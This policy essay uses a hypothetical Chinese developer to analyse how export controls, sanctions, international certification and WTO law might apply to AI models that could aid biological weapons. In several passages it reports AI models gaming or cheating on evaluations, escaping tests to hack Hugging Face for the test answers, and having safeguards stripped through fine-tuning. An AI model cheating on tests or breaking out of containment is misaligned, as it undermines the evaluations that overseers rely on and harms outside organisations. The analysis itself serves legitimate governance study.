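A list can have all four features and still be accused of sparing the powerful. FATF has the best answer to that charge, because it reviews its own members and has put some of them on its grey list, including Iceland, South Africa and Turkey. Yet in 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, and the country stayed off the list because its other ratings were good enough. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, and FATF raised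 the rating in 2024. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

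## A safety listing of an AI developer, worked through

This example uses an invented Chinese company, Orrin, to show how officials might list a developer because people could misuse its model. Orrin has opened a new model to paying customers as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights 30 days later. In the first week, a government laboratory finds that the model gives enough help with biological weapons to get someone with basic scientific training past steps where such people usually fail.

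### The trigger

Officials first need to decide what finding is bad enough to act on. Anthropic uses two levels for its own models. The lower level is help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want a known biological weapon, and the higher level is help for experts who want a new one. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly give help at the lower level. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry.

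These American models might also meet a trigger based on capability alone, but their developers host them and can keep the safeguards on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, has already stripped the safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. A fair trigger would therefore require both that the model gives serious help without its safeguards and that the developer is about to release it in a form that lets anyone remove them.

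The first part is hard to establish before the release. The US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. That result shows how willing the model is to answer, but not how useful its answers would be to an attacker. OpenAI used a better method for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result.

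Outsiders cannot do this without the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) planned to run its usual cyber tests once Moonshot had published the weights. Officials would probably have to judge Orrin on tests that understate the danger.

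Officials would also have little time. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. At that pace, they would have eight days left before Orrin published its weights.

### The legal ground

Biological weapons fit present law fairly well. In *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, Congress set out the purposes of export controls, which include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. In the Code's *Additional authorities*, it also told the Commerce Department to keep a list of foreign persons who pose such a threat.

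BIS has already applied this reasoning to AI. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that it may list foreign companies that train models for parties headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo if those models "could support" weapons of mass destruction, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". The statement deals mainly with data centres that train models for Chinese customers, but its wording also seems to cover a Chinese developer that trains its own models.

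The weak point is that Orrin does not make weapons and may not want to help anyone who does. BIS would have to argue that publishing the weights is itself a significant risk to US interests. Its case would be stronger if it had told Orrin about the test result and Orrin had decided to publish anyway.

Executive Order 13382 also provides a suitable legal basis for financial sanctions. It allows the government to freeze the assets of foreigners whose activities "pose a risk of materially contributing to" the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Americans could probably still download the model, because informational materials are exempt.

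Other dangers fit the export-control law less well.

| What the tests find | Fit with the purposes Congress listed |
|---|---|
| The model helps novices make biological weapons | Good: weapons of mass destruction are a named purpose |
| It writes working attacks on power grids | Fair: the law covers activities undertaken "specifically" to disrupt critical infrastructure, which describes the attacker better than the developer |
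| It escapes from a test and breaks into other companies' computers | Poor: nobody intended the harm |
| It manipulates or deceives its users | Poor: no weapon, terrorist or foreign army is involved |

Officials could still try to list a developer for the last two by calling AI safety a foreign policy interest. Congress allows export controls that carry out US foreign policy, and BIS's regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Part 744*, counts protecting human rights as a foreign policy interest. After Changji Esquel's defeat in court, a developer would probably struggle to overturn a safety listing. But with a ground this flexible, developers would not know what to avoid. Congress also required officials to consider the economic effects first and to use controls "only to the extent necessary".

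### How often a good test would be wrong

Suppose the world has 200 developers like Orrin, of which 5 have a dangerous model. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous developers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average it flags 4.5 of the 5 dangerous developers and 9.75 of the 195 harmless ones, or about 14 in all. Only about 32 per cent of the flagged developers are dangerous, even though the test classifies 95 per cent of all developers correctly. This happens because there are so many more harmless developers that even a small error rate flags more of them than there are dangerous ones.

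A second independent test of the same quality helps a great deal if officials act only when both are positive.

| | Dangerous developers flagged | Harmless developers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Dangerous developers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 9.75 | 32% | 0.5 |
| Two independent tests | 4.05 | 0.49 | 89% | 0.95 |

Before any test, the odds that a given developer is dangerous are 5 to 195, or 1 to 39. A dangerous developer is 18 times as likely as a harmless one to test positive (90 per cent against 5 per cent), so a positive result raises the odds to 18 to 39. A second positive result multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 39, or about 8 to 1.

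But the second test almost doubles the number of dangerous developers that are missed. The result also depends on what share of developers are dangerous, which nobody knows. If only one developer in the 200 were dangerous, a developer that tested positive twice would have a 62 per cent chance of being dangerous.

One positive test raises the chance that Orrin is dangerous from 2.5 to 32 per cent, which might be enough for BIS's "significant risk" standard. But if BIS listed every developer that one test flagged, about two in three listings would be mistakes. At 32 per cent, listing still makes sense if a correct listing prevents more than about twice the harm that a mistaken one causes. A biological attack could be far worse than that, but a listing might not prevent one, because it cannot stop Orrin from publishing. The better response to the first result is to order a second test and ask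 Orrin to wait.

### Why independence is hard to get

The 89 per cent figure assumes that the two tests' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms and otherwise works as before. It would then clear only about 4.6 of the 9.75 harmless developers, and 44 per cent of the flags would be correct.

Two laboratories can make the same mistake if they test their models with the same questions. If those questions overstate the danger, both will raise the same false alarm. *BioTIER* describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often small or narrow. Developers also reuse them, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another new model, includes results on BioTIER itself.

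Using two institutions does not solve this. The British and American institutes evaluated Kimi K3 jointly, using a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Their agreement helps confirm that they ran the benchmark properly, but it counts as one test in the calculation. The model can also mislead both testers in the same way. UK AISI found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat on its cyber tests, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

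The best second test would measure something different from the first. If the first used written questions, the second could be a trial in which people try to plan or carry out the work with the model's help. Such trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small. The developer of Beam gave ten people access to its model and ten access to Kimi K3, and asked them to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

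The result was not statistically significant, but the developer still concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because 20 people are too few to rule out a rare but serious success, which is what matters with biological weapons. Both groups also had an AI model, so the trial could not show how much better they did than people without one. If a government used this trial against Moonshot, its case would depend mostly on one participant.

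Who runs the tests also affects how much others trust the results. A Just Security article notes that CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, and proposes adding to this evidence while the United States acts to "degrade China's AI developers". The reports are valuable, but if the government running the tests openly wants to weaken the companies, China will dismiss the results and allies may hesitate to accept them. A second test by a country without a leading developer of its own would be more convincing.

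### The instrument and the warning

The Entity List is the easiest instrument to justify against Orrin, but the threat of being listed may not worry the company much, since general controls already restrict its access to advanced chips. An asset freeze would hurt more because Orrin sells a hosted service abroad. It would also be harder to justify against a company that has not knowingly helped a weapon maker, so officials might reserve it for a developer that keeps serving customers it knows are dangerous.

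Either measure would work better if allies joined in. Congress wrote in the export-control law that one country's controls are generally less effective when the target can easily get the same items elsewhere.

Officials can use the threat only before the release. If BIS lists Orrin on day 10, the company has already been penalized and has less reason to hold the weights back. If BIS waits until day 40, copies of the weights are already circulating. The list therefore works best as a threat that BIS carries out only if Orrin publishes the weights instead of delaying.

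| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Orrin opens the hosted model and promises the weights on day 30 |
| 7 | The first test is positive, and officials order a second one of a different kind |
| 8 | Officials privately show Orrin and the Chinese government the result and ask for a delay |
| 18 | The second test and Orrin's reply are due |
| 20 | The End-User Review Committee approves a listing that BIS will publish only if the weights come out |
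| 30 | Orrin publishes the weights or holds them back |

This timetable is optimistic because it gives the second laboratory only 11 days, half the time CAISI needed for GLM-5.2, and requires the committee to vote well before its usual 30-day limit. If the second test is late, officials could still ask for more time, but they would be threatening a company that is more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

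Officials have more to gain than to lose by warning Orrin. Orrin might respond by publishing the weights at once, but without a warning they would come out on day 30 anyway, so the public would lose at most 22 days in which software firms, health authorities and others could have prepared. The Chinese government also needs to know, because it is the only government that can order Orrin to stop. Officials should keep the test details private, because an account of exactly how the model helps would itself help an attacker.

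### The exit conditions

Orrin could not recall weights it had already published, so the conditions for taking it off the list would have to concern its next models. BIS could require Orrin to:

- fine-tune each new model for the worst case before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss;
- let two laboratories that use different methods check the result;
- offer a model that fails only as a hosted service, and close the accounts of people who seem to be working on weapons.

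The last condition is realistic. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Orrin could also try to make its open models harder to misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a way to "lock" the weights of models trained on genetic data so that dangerous abilities are harder to restore by fine-tuning. It is too early to accept such a lock as sufficient, because it reduces the effect of standard fine-tuning and a determined attacker may find another way.

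A case from June 2026 shows how relief could come in stages. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later it let approved organisations use Mythos again, citing "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the department's letter did not elaborate on that commitment. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department later lifted the restrictions on both models. Orrin could reasonably get the same staged relief, but other developers could learn from its case only if BIS published what it had asked of Orrin.

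### American developers

BIS could not list Orrin if it were American, and most other trade lists also cover only foreign targets. Yet several of the most capable developers are American, as were the companies behind some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off. The models worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on public sale, and another was more powerful and unreleased. Hansen notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outside organisations.

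The joint tests of Kimi K3 support the same conclusion. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The most capable comparison models, with their safeguards off, succeeded at an average of 20 of the 41, TechInformed reports. The versions on sale have the safeguards on, so they may be safer in practice than a less skilled open-weight model. But the safeguards gave no protection in OpenAI's test, because OpenAI had turned them off.

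Hansen uses the incidents to argue for putting Chinese distillers on the Entity List. She reasons that a larger American lead would give American companies time to slow down and test more thoroughly. The argument is coherent, but the listing would not require those companies to spend the time on safety. They might use it to win customers or build a stronger model instead.

The government has trade powers over American developers, as the June restrictions showed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind of notice BIS normally uses to tell an exporter about a risky customer. The letter required a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then withdrew both models from all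 users.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That ground fits export-control law more easily than a general worry about safety would. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply, so the law may not cover access at all.

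The letter took effect faster than any listing could and was fully effective against a hosted model. It also had fewer safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. An American developer can therefore face a sudden order without a committee vote, while a foreign developer can stay listed after the reason for the listing is gone. If Congress wanted a consistent safety policy, it could set one test for dangerous models and enforce it through domestic law for American developers and trade lists for foreign ones.

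### Certifying countries

Some researchers would build that consistency into an international agreement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its inspectors would check whether a country had adopted agreed safety standards and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee the developers, partly to keep trade secrets from an international body.

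Members would use trade to put pressure on uncertified countries. They would refuse imports of products that contain AI from those countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions itself to be certified. That requirement is the cleverest part of the plan. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which governments are tempted to leave to others, but here the restrictions would apply automatically and governments would have to make an effort to avoid them.

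The national rules could require a licence to train any model that uses more than a set amount of computing. Trager and colleagues give 10^24 operations as an example and expect the number to change. Under such a system, Orrin would have needed its own regulator's approval before training the model and again before releasing it. If the regulator approved a dangerous release, the whole country could lose its certificate. The United States would have to meet the same standard.

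The main difficulty is getting the largest countries to join. If neither the United States nor China were certified, members would have to give up most advanced AI or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues admit that the strict version needs more political will at the start and could collapse if one key market left. They suggest a smaller group of countries could start. Customs officers would also struggle to recognise banned AI inside imported products.

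Later proposals focus more on inspecting developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring developers above a computing threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would suit Orrin's case better than a trade ban, because the pause would come before the weights were finished. But the audits would have to be reliable, and the methods for them are still an open problem.

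*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looks to the main world trade agreements and the treaty on safety at sea as models, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate" existing institutions.

### World trade law

A country that lost trade because of a safety listing or a missing certificate could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's rules on goods would cover a ban on chip sales, and its rules on services might cover a ban on a hosted model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a debate over how far these rules apply to AI. Publishing a model's weights for free might not count as trade.

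A WTO member must generally treat goods from all other members alike, and must not treat imported goods worse than its own. A rule that singled out Chinese models would break this principle of equal treatment unless an exception applied.

The general exceptions allow measures "necessary" to protect human life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide what is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure helps, how much it restricts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues draw this test from two cases, one on South Korean beef sales and one on American gambling laws. They think AI controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass it.

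That is plausible for biological weapons, where the aim is extremely important. The government would not need scientific consensus either. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos and ruled that a country may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if it is "qualified and respected", as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out. A careful test of Orrin's model could meet that standard even if other experts disagreed with it. It is harder to show that a listing would help enough, because it would not stop people from using a model Orrin had already published.

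The gambling case shows the risk of exempting domestic companies. The United States had banned online betting from abroad, and in 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals. But the United States lost on one point because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied equally to American companies. If Washington banned a Chinese open-weight model but allowed an equally dangerous American one, it would risk the same ruling.

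The closest precedent for certifying countries is a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it, partly because the United States had demanded essentially the same methods from every country and negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted other methods that worked as well and offered talks to the countries it had left out. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme. An AI certificate would therefore be legally safer if it depended on results, such as whether a regulator stops dangerous releases, and let each country choose its own methods.

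The security exception is simpler to invoke but narrow. In certain circumstances, it lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, in a case about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that panels can check whether a war or other emergency in international relations exists, but found that one did and ruled for Russia. In 2022 another panel rejected the security defence for American steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no such emergency.

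A biological attack would plainly threaten essential security interests, but a dangerous test result may not amount to an emergency between states. The government could also rely on a separate clause covering obligations under the UN Charter, because Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all countries to keep controls against the spread of biological weapons. That argument is untested for AI, and it would not cover a model whose only fault was deceiving its users.

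A country that loses such a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States did this with the steel and aluminium decisions, which left them without legal force.
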